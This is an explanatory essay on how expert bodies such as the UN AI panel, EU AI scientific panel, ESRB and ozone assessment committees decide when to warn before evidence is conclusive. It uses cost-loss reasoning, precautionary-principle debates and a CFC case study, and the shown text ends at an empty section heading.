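# How expert bodies issue early warnings before evidence on a technology risk is conclusive

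## What an early warning is and who issues one

An early warning is a statement by an expert body, made before the evidence is conclusive, that a serious harm may be coming. The body may publish the statement or send it privately to someone who can act on it. Scientific panels, health committees and financial supervisors have issued such warnings about refrigerants, viruses and bank lending, and more recently about artificial intelligence (AI).

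Expert bodies issue early warnings because conclusive evidence may arrive too late to be of use. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, a panel of 40 experts wrote that governments face an "evidence dilemma" over AI. Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but the time to decide may have passed before they have it. The panel attributed this to research lagging behind development. It cited one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if a study takes a year from first test to publication, the leading systems at publication can complete such tasks three to eight times as long as those the tested systems could.

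The dilemma is older than AI. At Rio in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, the European Court of Justice held in a case about mad cow disease (BSE) that European institutions may protect people before the reality and seriousness of a health risk are fully apparent. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* quotes both among about a dozen similar texts. The agency had already reviewed a century of hazards, from asbestos to overfishing. Its 2001 chapter *Twelve late lessons* reported that the gap between the first credible warning and effective action was often decades, and in some cases more than a century. The chapter also said that science's ability to innovate was outpacing its ability to anticipate the consequences. The UN panel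 wrote something similar about AI 25 years later.

Evidence on AI is delayed for a different reason, though. The technology changes while researchers are still studying it, whereas evidence on asbestos and many chemicals came late because the harm was slow to appear.

### Hazard, risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a toxic dust, a virus or an AI model's ability to break into computer networks. A signal is an observation or theoretical result that is evidence of a harm but does not prove it. Examples include a cluster of rare cancers among workers at one factory and a calculation that a gas could damage the upper atmosphere.

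Signs of harm are found only if someone looks for them. The European Environment Agency criticises British ministers for continuing to cite the absence of evidence of harm during the BSE affair while nobody was collecting that evidence. This treated "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm", a claim that needs support from a search that could have found the harm.

The agency uses "risk" more narrowly than everyday speech does, for cases in which experts can list all the possible outcomes and have adequate grounds for assigning a probability to each. A motor insurer with decades of accident records is roughly in that position. Under uncertainty, experts know the possible outcomes but lack the data or theory to estimate their probabilities, because the activity is new or its setting is too complex or variable. Under ignorance, there are possible outcomes that nobody has thought of. For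 example, nobody had considered whether chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the stratosphere until researchers first proposed a mechanism in 1974.

These conditions limit what experts can honestly put into a warning. Under risk in the narrow sense, they can give a probability and show where it came from. Under uncertainty, they can describe a plausible route to harm and explain why they take it seriously, but any probability they give is a judgement, not a measured frequency. Under ignorance, they cannot warn of anything specific.

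Even then, the agency thinks regulators can do more than wait. Some properties of a substance are warning signs in themselves: it is new, it persists for decades, it spreads everywhere, and it cannot be recovered once released. Chemists knew most of this about CFCs at the outset. They could not infer from it that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but they could infer that any problem would be global and take many years to go away.

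Ignorance can also mean that one part of society has the relevant fact but the people making the decision do not. The agency calls this institutional ignorance and finds it in most of its case studies. The remedy is to report the fact to those people, not to do more research. This matters for AI because, as the United Nations panel notes, computing power, data and the expertise to evaluate models are concentrated in the places where AI is built, and most governments have no way to inspect the systems they depend on.

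### The parts of a warning

A warning starts when someone, such as a doctor, a monitoring station's staff or a company's own testers, observes a signal. The observer is often too junior or too remote from decision-makers to warn them directly, so the signal needs escalation, which means passing it to a higher authority or a higher alert level. Escalation often fails. In many of the European Environment Agency's cases, adequate information existed well before regulators acted, but either it did not reach them in time or they discounted it.

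The body that receives the signal then applies a standard of proof, which is the strength of evidence it requires before it warns or recommends action. The standard can range from reasoned suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt. A body that has never written down its standard still has one, but outsiders cannot tell what it is, and it may change from case to case.

Next, a committee judges whether the evidence meets the standard. Its members rarely agree on everything, so its rules determine how much they can disagree and still issue a warning. The UN panel, for example, works by broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

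The committee then has to word its statement so that readers can tell how likely the harm is and how well founded that estimate is. Some bodies issue different grades of statement. Denmark's Systemic Risk Council, which monitors the country's financial system, issues an "observation" when risks may be building up and should be watched closely, and a "warning" only when the indications are clear. Recipients of an observation have no duty to act on it.

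A trigger links the statement to action. It is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges or entitles a body to notify, meet, warn or act. The amended International Health Regulations, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), oblige a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. By contrast, the scientific panel that advises the European Union on AI may raise an alert when it has reason to suspect a danger, but does not have to. A trigger can also come near the start of the process, as in the health example, where the state must notify the WHO before any committee has met.

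The last step is the audience's response, and even a well-executed warning can fail to prevent harm if decision-makers don't act on it. The European Environment Agency found that decision-makers had effectively ignored some warnings, including ones that were by then both loud and late, because of short-term economic and political pressures.

### Who issues warnings

Expert bodies differ in what they may do once they have reached a judgement, and they fall into four kinds.

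- A national academy of sciences may only assess: it reviews the evidence and publishes its conclusions, and officials are normally free to ignore them.
- An emergency committee advises a named decision-maker, in this case the Director-General of WHO, since WHO determines whether an event is an international emergency "with advice from external experts".
- The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the stability of the EU's financial system as a whole, warns formally, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) requires it to issue warnings when it identifies significant risks.
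- The EU's scientific panel on AI can set an investigation in motion: under *Article 90* of the EU's AI Act it may send a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model, after which the European Commission may use its investigative powers.

The UN's AI panel is in the same group as the academies, because its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Its report set out findings on what AI can do and what could go wrong. In the accompanying release from the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres, rather than the panel, urged leaders to act "without delay".

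None of these bodies can order anyone to act, and they differ in how far they can require a response. The ESRB has no binding powers, as the Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)* notes, but its recommendations carry an "act or explain" rule, under which the addressee must report what it has done and justify any inaction. A warning alone carries no such duty, so the board must propose a remedy before it can demand an answer. An alert from the EU's AI panel does not oblige the Commission to take any particular action, since under the law the Commission only "may" use its powers.

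It also matters who can start the process. WHO's emergency committee gives its views at the Director-General's request, so it cannot issue a warning unless the Director-General asks. The EU's AI panel can act without a request, and may base its alerts on information that its members gathered on their own initiative.

Issuing a warning also requires a vote. The ESRB can adopt a warning by a simple majority of the voting members present, with a quorum of two-thirds, so the votes of just over a third of its voting members can be enough. To publish the warning, or to adopt a recommendation, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast. This makes it fairly easy to warn in private and harder to warn in public, which is sensible in finance because a public warning can itself start a run. Under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert from the AI panel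 needs a simple majority of all its members, whether or not they take part. The Commission announced a panel of 60 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so an alert needs 31 votes and an absence is in effect a vote against.

The subject of a warning can be restricted too. The ESRB may warn in general terms about a trend across the whole financial system, but a qualified alert must concern a particular AI model and name a contact at the company that provides it. The evidence need only give the panel "reason to suspect", but Article 90 would be awkward to use for concerns about the direction of the field as a whole or possible interactions among many models.

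### Two ways to be wrong

An expert body that has to decide whether to warn before the evidence is conclusive can make two mistakes. It raises a false alarm if it warns of a harm that would not have occurred even if no one had acted on the warning. It makes the second mistake, a missed warning, if it fails to warn, or warns too late, of a harm that then occurs.

| | Without a response, the harm would occur | Even without a response, the harm would not occur |
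|---|---|---|
| **The body warns in time** | Justified warning | False alarm |
| **The body does not warn in time** | Missed warning | Justified silence |

Statisticians call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors, or false positives and false negatives, but usage varies. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) uses "false negative" for a case where early warnings existed and no one took preventive action. Such a case belongs in the top left cell of the table above, because the experts were right and the response failed. Judging how well expert bodies warn requires separating failures to warn from failures to act on a warning, since better science does little to fix the second kind.

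Scientific custom guards against false positives more than false negatives. The European Environment Agency's editors summed up this custom as "not being wrong is more important than being safe". A researcher who tests whether the concentration of a pollutant has risen, for example, assumes that it has not, and drops that assumption only if chance alone would produce so large a rise less than one time in 20, or one in 100. This guards well against false positives but offers no protection against false negatives, which become more likely as samples get smaller and natural variation gets larger. Samples are often small because monitoring is expensive.

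Given the same evidence, a body that lowers its standard of proof will miss fewer real risks but issue more false alarms, and a stricter standard has the opposite effect. How far it should lower the standard depends on how likely the risk is to be real and how much harm each kind of mistake would do, a trade-off that a simple formula can express. Better evidence reduces both kinds of error, but it takes time to collect, and waiting for it may delay a justified warning.

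Another difficulty in judging warnings afterwards is that the table's columns depend on what would have happened without a response, which nobody observes. If a body warns, governments act and no harm follows, the outcome looks the same whether the action averted a disaster or there was never going to be one.

A warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it and averted the harm. Suppose a body issues ten warnings, four about real dangers and six false alarms, and the response averts the harm in three of the four real cases. An onlooker sees only one disaster and concludes that the body was wrong 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If a share *p* of warnings are justified and the response averts the harm in a share *r* of those, the apparent rate of false alarms is 1 − *p*(1 − *r*). This rate reaches 100% when every warning is justified and every response succeeds.

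Evaluators can sometimes partly reconstruct what would have happened without the warning. They can look at places that ignored it, damage that began before the response took effect, or later research into whether the supposed mechanism was real. Without such evidence, a body that raised a false alarm can claim that its warning averted a disaster. That claim is harder to make when the body has recorded in advance what it expects to happen if nobody responds.

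## How much evidence should be enough to warn

Weather forecasters have long weighed false alarms against missed warnings with a formula called the cost-loss rule.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and entirely prevents a harm that would cost *L*. Without the precaution, the harm will occur with probability *p*. Anyone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. Anyone who does nothing pays *L* with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing, which averages *pL*. The precaution is therefore the cheaper choice on average when *C* is less than *pL*, or

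*p* > *C*/*L*.

*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) derives a rule for an organiser deciding whether to cancel an event because of the weather, but the rule applies equally to a regulator deciding whether to warn about a suspect chemical.

Suppose a precaution costs 2 and would prevent a harm that costs 100, so the threshold for acting is a 2% probability of harm. Experts initially think there is a 1% chance that the hazard is real and will cause the harm. The expected loss is 1, which is less than the cost of the precaution, so they should not act. They then observe a signal that is five times as likely if the hazard is real as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 4.8%, and the expected loss rises to 4.8. This is more than the precaution costs, so by the rule they should act, although the chance that there is no danger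 is still above 95%.

Over a hundred such cases, the precautions would cost 200 in total. They would be wasted in about 95 cases, but in the other five or so they would together prevent losses of about 480.

In this example, a signal only has to be slightly more than twice as likely under a real hazard to justify the precaution. A body that insisted on being 95% sure would need evidence nearly 1,900 times likelier. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition for a warning system to do better than never acting:

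*H*/*F* > [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *s*)/*s*].

Here *H* is the share of harmful events that the system warns of, *F* is the share of harmless cases in which it warns anyway, *r* is *C*/*L*, and *s* is the share of cases in which the harm occurs. If *r* stays at 2% but the harm occurs only once in 10,000 cases, the required ratio rises from about 2 to about 204. Warnings of rare harms therefore need signals that separate harmful cases from harmless ones very well, unless the harm is so large that *r* is tiny.

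A few cases can be enough to justify a warning when chance alone would seldom produce such a cluster. The European Environment Agency describes three hazards on which regulators acted promptly after four to seven cases of very rare cancers or of reduced sperm counts. Two of these hazards were the drug diethylstilboestrol (DES) and the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride.

The cost-loss rule minimises the average loss, which may not be what a body worried about catastrophe wants. Stephenson simulated a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes about once a month, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss was lowest when the system warned on 8% of the harmless days, but the total in unusually bad months was lowest when it warned on 23% of them.

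The rule also depends heavily on the estimate of *L*. If a panel puts the loss at a million and the precaution at 2, the threshold is two in a million. No panel can reliably tell a probability of that size from one a hundred times smaller, so the rule no longer distinguishes a serious suspicion from an idle one.

### Acting now or waiting for better evidence

The rule so far covers only a choice between acting now and never acting, but a body can usually also wait. Jewson and colleagues extend it to an organiser who can cancel a Saturday event on Thursday, or wait for Friday's more accurate forecast and cancel then for a higher fee. If the organiser waits, a bad forecast on Friday means paying the higher fee, and a good forecast that turns out to be wrong means suffering the full loss. Cancelling on Thursday makes sense only if Thursday's fee is lower than the average cost of waiting. If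 the fee is the same on both days, there is no reason to cancel early.

The weather cannot ruin a Saturday event before Saturday, but a toxic chemical can do damage while experts are still studying it. For the hazard with a probability of 4.8%, we can assume that a year of research would settle whether it is real and that the precaution will still cost 2 next year, ignoring the price of the research. If no damage can occur in the meantime, waiting costs about 0.1 on average (a 4.8% chance of paying 2). That is far better than paying 2 now, even though the probability is above the threshold. But if a real hazard has a chance *d* of doing its damage before the research is finished, waiting costs 0.048 × [100*d* + 2(1 − *d*)] on average, so acting immediately is better once *d* exceeds about 40%.

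Economists call the gain from postponing an irreversible decision until more is known "quasi-option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that the owner could clear for farmland. Clearing the forest later is worth 140. Keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it does not. An owner who waits to find out can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, which at even odds averages 230. Committing now to keep the forest forever averages 190. Clearing it now is final, so the owner could not act on any later discovery.

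Quasi-option value, the benefit of keeping options open while learning more, is usually an argument for caution about development, but it can equally support caution about regulation. The OECD points out that in climate policy, governments can neither recover the money they spend on cutting emissions nor undo the warming if they delay. Waiting is also useless if research cannot resolve the uncertainty. Few studies estimate how much quasi-option value matters in practice. One study of forests in Costa Rica found that it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

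### What a warning costs

Warning of a harm has drawbacks beyond those of taking precautions against it. Preparing the statement takes work, the warning causes alarm, and the body loses credibility if nothing happens. If a warning's only effect were to make governments take the full precaution, it would therefore need slightly stronger evidence than the precaution itself.

The case for warning earlier is that recipients can start with something cheaper than the precaution, such as monitoring or research. In the example, the precaution was not worth taking at the initial probability of 1%. But suppose a warning would lead to a study that settled the matter before any damage occurred, and the two together would cost 0.3. Warning would then cost 0.32 on average, including a 1% chance of having to pay 2 for the precaution, while staying silent would bring an expected loss of 1. On these figures,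 the body should warn at any probability above about 0.3%, well below the 2% at which the precaution would be worth taking without a study.

The need to stay credible, however, raises the threshold for warning. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, then *C* is $60, *L* is $600, and the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 10%. As many as nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

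Roulston and Smith then assume that people are less likely to obey warnings if the body issues them at a lower threshold. In the simplest version, a share *t* of people obey warnings issued at threshold *t*, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the precaution costs almost nothing. The warnings then cover a share 1 − *t*² of the expected loss, but only a share *t* of people respond, so the loss averted is proportional to *t*(1 − *t*²). The loss averted is greatest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%. If everyone obeyed, the best threshold would be close to zero. At the time, the UK's Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather.

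Applying the 58% figure to rare catastrophes would be a mistake. Roulston and Smith find that raising the threshold cuts the average cost by less than 5% when high probabilities are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms. Such an audience responds only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. A body that stays silent to protect its credibility may therefore gain little. Roulston and Smith also assume the relationship between threshold and obedience, which in practice would have to be estimated from measured false-alarm rates and responses.

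### Standards of proof in law and public health

Most laws express the threshold as a phrase rather than a number, and the phrases imply very different strengths of evidence. In the European Environment Agency's chapter on precaution, David Gee arranged some of these phrases on a scale based on one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

| Strength of evidence | Phrase | What it has justified |
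|---|---|---|
| Very weak (1–10%) | Low risk | Buying household fire insurance |
| Weak (10–33%) | Scientific suspicion of risk | Precautions against a chemical under Sweden's 1973 law |
| Weak (10–33%) | Available pertinent information | A provisional trade restriction under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
| Moderate (33–65%) | Reasonable grounds for concern | Precautionary measures under the European Commission's 2000 policy |
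| Moderate (33–65%) | Balance of probabilities | Judgments in many civil cases |
| Strong (65–90%) | Sufficient scientific evidence | A trade restriction to protect health under WTO rules |
| Very strong (90–99%) | Beyond all reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions, and accepting that a suspect chemical is safe under Sweden's 1973 law |

Swedish law sets a lower standard of evidence for restricting a chemical than for clearing it. Regulators need only show a reasonable suspicion of harm, after which the manufacturer has to prove safety almost beyond doubt. WTO rules also have two standards and accept weaker evidence for provisional restrictions. This fits the argument about irreversibility, because a government can lift a provisional restriction if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

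A response can also vary with the strength of the evidence. Under a 1984 scheme for workers exposed to radiation, British Nuclear Fuels paid partial compensation when the probability that radiation had caused a worker's illness was between 20% and 50%, and full compensation when it was above 50%.

The percentages are mostly Gee's interpretation, and the table above omits one misleading entry. Gee lists statistical significance as very strong evidence, but a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20 does not make a hazard 95% likely. If the hazard was 1% likely before the test, and the test would detect a real hazard 80% of the time, a significant result at that level raises the probability to only about 14%. This is "weak" on Gee's scale, though it may still be more than enough for a warning.

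The idea of matching the standard of evidence to the consequences, in effect raising *p* as *C* rises, is older than any of these treaties. In 1965, the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill wrote that "relatively slight evidence" might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, since little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong. He thought fair evidence might be enough to replace a possibly carcinogenic oil in a workplace, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home or give up smoking.

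When an expert body does not make clear which standard of evidence it is using, readers may apply their own. In 2010, Interphone, a 13-country study of mobile phones and brain cancer, reported suggestions of a higher risk among the heaviest users but concluded that biases and errors prevented a causal interpretation. On the same day, the BBC reported that there was no proof of a cancer risk, while *The Telegraph* reported that half an hour's use a day increased the risk.

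### The precautionary principle

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and experts facing a new technology may have no good basis for one. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. In its weak form, as in the Rio declaration, uncertainty is not a good reason to put off measures against a serious threat. The strong form appears in the 1998 Wingspread statement, in which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists called for precautions against threats to health or the environment even where science had not established cause and effect. They also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes that the strong form, unlike the weak one, covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible.

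In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each creates risks. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market, for example, protects patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind.

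In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a wider version of this criticism. Critics say that the weak form is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty, and that the strong form is incoherent. The charge of triviality is weaker than it looks, because officials can still demand near certainty in practice even if no one defends doing so in principle. In another chapter for the European Environment Agency, the environmental health researcher Philippe Grandjean writes that authorities have too often put off prevention partly because convincing evidence was supposedly missing.

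Defenders of the strong form have several answers to the charge of incoherence. One is to require a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies. Steel replies that the evidence for a precaution's side effects can also reach that level, and then the principle still recommends both taking and not taking the precaution. Another answer is to consider only the danger at hand. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection is being cautious about infection, even if the prescription adds to antibiotic resistance. But Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant side effect, and Sunstein complains about this same narrow view.

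Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, restricts the principle to cases where nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to avert catastrophe and costs very little, and any alternative might end in catastrophe. In those cases, Gardiner would use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a precaution costs 2 and the possible loss is 100, maximin favours the precaution however unlikely the harm. The restrictions avoid Sunstein's paradox, but Steel objects that they leave only easy cases, in which other decision rules would give the same answer. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles from weak to strong.

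In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs defends the strong precautionary principle as a rule about who has to produce the evidence. He argues that it makes firms research the risks of their products before harm occurs, and that it allows some risk and takes trade-offs into account. This answers the charge of paralysis well, but a regulator still has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

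Steel thinks the best answer is proportionality, or matching the response to the size of the risk, but he says its advocates have left the idea too vague to settle the matter. The European Environment Agency's definition of the principle similarly calls for an "appropriate strength of scientific evidence" and for weighing the pros and cons of both action and inaction. This definition avoids Sunstein's objection, but it is close to the cost-loss rule without the numbers. Philosophers still dispute whether precaution has a separate role when people cannot rank the likelihoods or compare the values at stake. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* argues that it may.

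### Who should choose the standard

Someone has to judge how bad a harm would be and how much is worth giving up to avoid it. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists should make these judgements when they assess evidence.

In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" means the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

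Heather Douglas extended this argument in 2000 to choices made earlier in the research. Pathologists who examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, for example, disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as showing tumours makes a false alarm more likely, and leaving them out makes a missed hazard more likely.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide how to act on them. Roulston and Smith make a practical case for the same division of labour in forecasting. A forecaster who gives only a yes-or-no warning has to guess the users' costs, losses and tolerance of false alarms, whereas a probability lets users take account of these themselves. If the probability is 4.8%, someone whose threshold is 2% should take precautions and someone whose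 threshold is 10% should not, so a single instruction would be wrong for one of them.

A panel deciding whether to warn can follow Jeffrey only in part. It can publish a probability instead of an alarm, but it cannot assess and report on every conceivable hazard, so it needs some standard for which ones to raise. Readers cannot infer a probability of 0.2% from the panel's silence, and they may well assume there is no danger. According to Steel, the most common objection to Rudner is that accepting a hypothesis is not the same as acting on it. Even if that objection succeeds against Rudner's general claim, a panel cannot rely on it here, because both issuing and withholding a warning are acts.

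However, Rudner's argument does not justify inflating a probability on the grounds that the harm would be terrible. Suppose a panel believes that the probability is 4.8% but reports 10% to be safe. A government for which the precaution costs 8 and the loss would be 100 will then take the precaution, because its expected loss appears to be 10 when it is only 4.8. The government had already included the severity of the harm in the loss, so the panel has counted it a second time. The panel should use its values to decide whether to speak, and then report its honest estimate of the probability.

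Panel members who are experts in toxicology or computing have no special authority over how much society should give up for safety. A legislature can set the standard for them, as the European Union did with "reason to suspect" for its AI panel, although the members still have to decide what counts as a reason. Gee adds that scientists on risk committees may need to consider the consequences of their judgements as well as causation. They can do so by describing the consequences of each kind of mistake. When an estimate depends on borderline judgements, like those about the rat livers, they can also publish the estimate that the opposite judgements would have produced.

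## Warning from theory before damage is measured: the ozone layer

In the 1970s, several expert bodies warned that CFCs would thin the ozone layer. Nobody had measured any damage, and the experts' calculations implied that nobody could measure it for decades.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, which begins 8 to 16 km above the ground and ends at about 50 km. It absorbs nearly all of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet radiation, but at sea-level pressure, all the ozone in the stratosphere would form a layer no more than 3 mm thick, as Nangle notes in *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989).

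### How chlorine destroys ozone

The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published the theory in June 1974. The lower atmosphere contained roughly as much of the two main CFCs as industry had ever produced, so hardly anything could be removing them. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with other gases near the ground. They drift upwards until, at heights of 20 to 40 km, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

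Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide loses its oxygen to a free oxygen atom (O), which frees the chlorine to react with ozone again. A tiny amount of chlorine can therefore destroy a great deal of ozone. The US government scientist Albritton writes in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that each chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules.

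The size of the loss depends on how much of the chlorine is active at any time. Chlorine can take hydrogen from methane and become hydrogen chloride (HCl), or chlorine monoxide can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call these products reservoirs because they hold chlorine without destroying ozone until other reactions release it. In particular, hydroxyl (OH), a fragment of a water molecule, frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. Over the next ten years, experts revised their estimates of ozone loss mainly because laboratories kept measuring new speeds for reactions like these.

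Molina and Rowland calculated that the two CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If emissions stayed constant, concentrations would rise to between 10 and 30 times their level at the time, and any damage would continue long after emissions stopped. They wrote that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacted on particles in the stratosphere.

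Natural variation hid any loss that had already occurred. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), which brought together the main US agencies concerned, estimated the loss to date at 0.5% to 1%, or possibly 2%. But ozone over the middle latitudes varied by about 10% from day to day in winter and by 25% between seasons. Over the northern hemisphere, it had risen by 5 to 10% between 1955 and 1970, probably for natural reasons. The task force thought that scientists could attribute a fall to human activity only if the average dropped by 5 to 10% and stayed that low for several years.

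### From 7% to 16.5% and back

After five months' work, the task force concluded that CFCs were "a legitimate cause for concern" and that emissions at the 1972 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. It relied on independent calculations that agreed within about a factor of two. It also named two discoveries that could undermine these calculations: a natural process that removed chlorine, or a natural source of chlorine so large that the industrial contribution hardly mattered.

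Its estimate of the harm was less certain. For each 1% of ozone lost, the range was 2,100 to 15,000 extra cases a year of the less dangerous skin cancers among light-skinned Americans, with a median of 6,000. If the effect is proportional, the median implies about 42,000 extra cases a year for a 7% loss, compared with about 300,000 existing cases a year at the time. About 1% of such cases were fatal.

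The task force thought that, unless new evidence removed the concern, the United States would have to limit the two main CFCs to uses that did not release them, apart from refilling existing refrigerators and air conditioners. If the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the assessment, regulators should begin writing rules, which could take effect by January 1978. Under this standard of proof, continued doubt would not be enough to stop regulation.

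The Academy's two reports of September 1976 also gave a best estimate of about 7% for the eventual ozone loss at 1973 emission rates, with a range from 2% to 20%. Kaufman (1977), in *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes this range as an uncertainty of about a factor of three in either direction. The loss would reach only 3.5% after 50 years, so anyone waiting to measure a fall of at least 5% would have had to wait beyond 2026.

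The Academy's committee was almost certain that some regulation would eventually be needed, but it recommended waiting up to two years for better measurements. According to the magazine Resources, the committee calculated that halving emissions in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1%. The delay might cause fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later.

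Within a month, without waiting for more research, the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning CFCs from hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants. Other agencies soon announced similar plans for pesticides and household cleaners. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* recounts that the United States banned non-essential uses of CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. By then the two years had largely passed, so the agencies and the Academy had disagreed mostly about whether to prepare the rules while the research continued.

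The research did not settle the matter as the Academy had hoped. In 1979, a new Academy panel raised the estimate of ozone loss to 16.5%, with half of it in the next 30 years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) contrasted this with a British government report, which found the science so limited that such estimates were of doubtful significance. A United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) committee, which included delegates from 11 countries and the chemical manufacturers' association, considered both reports that November. *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (UNEP, 1980) gave the committee's most probable loss as 15% and recorded that the delegates differed over how much confidence the prediction deserved. The committee calculated that about 2% of the ozone should already have gone, but the monitoring network could not detect a trend smaller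 than 3 to 6%.

The estimates then fell. The atmospheric chemist Cicerone put the loss at perhaps 6% in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the Academy's next report. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account of the affair, the Academy had concluded by 1984 that total ozone might even increase.

| Assessment | CFC emissions assumed | Eventual change in total ozone | Main reasons for the change |
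|---|---|---|---|
| US task force, 1975 | Constant at 1972 rate | About −7%, with calculations agreeing within a factor of two | First official estimate |
| National Academy, 1976 | Constant at 1973 rate | About −7%, range −2% to −20% | Little change |
| National Academy, 1979 | Continued worldwide use | −16.5% | Faster reaction of nitric oxide (NO) with HO₂ |
| UNEP committee, 1979 | Constant at 1977 rate | About −15% | Same generation of models |
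| Cicerone, 1982 | Constant at 1975 rate | About −6% | Faster reactions that remove hydroxyl |
| National Academy, 1984 | Several gases changing together | Possible increase | Revised chemistry and growth in other gases |

Most of these revisions changed the estimated ozone loss by changing the calculated amount of hydroxyl, which releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride. Nitric oxide produces hydroxyl when it reacts with HO₂, a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, so a faster reaction means more active chlorine and a larger loss. After 1979, laboratories found that hydroxyl reacted faster than they had thought with nitric acid, hydrogen peroxide and two other compounds. Modellers therefore calculated less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere, and so less active chlorine.

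These small corrections to individual reactions could reverse a policy based only on the best estimate. A government prepared to restrict CFCs only for a loss above 10% would have had no reason to act in 1976, good reason in 1979 and none again in 1982. The Academy's 1976 range was a better guide, because every best estimate in the next six years fell inside it. Cicerone expected the estimates to keep oscillating.

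The prediction for ozone at a height of about 40 km hardly changed. Cicerone wrote that there was no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly deplete ozone there, where chlorine monoxide is most abundant relative to other forms of chlorine. But most ozone is lower down, where the chemistry was less certain and extra ozone might form as the ozone above thinned. The total amount of ozone could therefore change very little even if the amount in the upper stratosphere changed a lot. Cicerone thought researchers had concentrated too much on the total and too little on changes in where the ozone was.

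Similar theory had led to an earlier alarm in the early 1970s, when Americans worried that nitrogen oxides from a planned fleet of supersonic aircraft would destroy ozone. By 1979, the UNEP committee thought this effect was of minor importance. In 1984, someone looking only at the totals could reasonably have expected the warning about CFCs to end the same way.

### What the modellers missed

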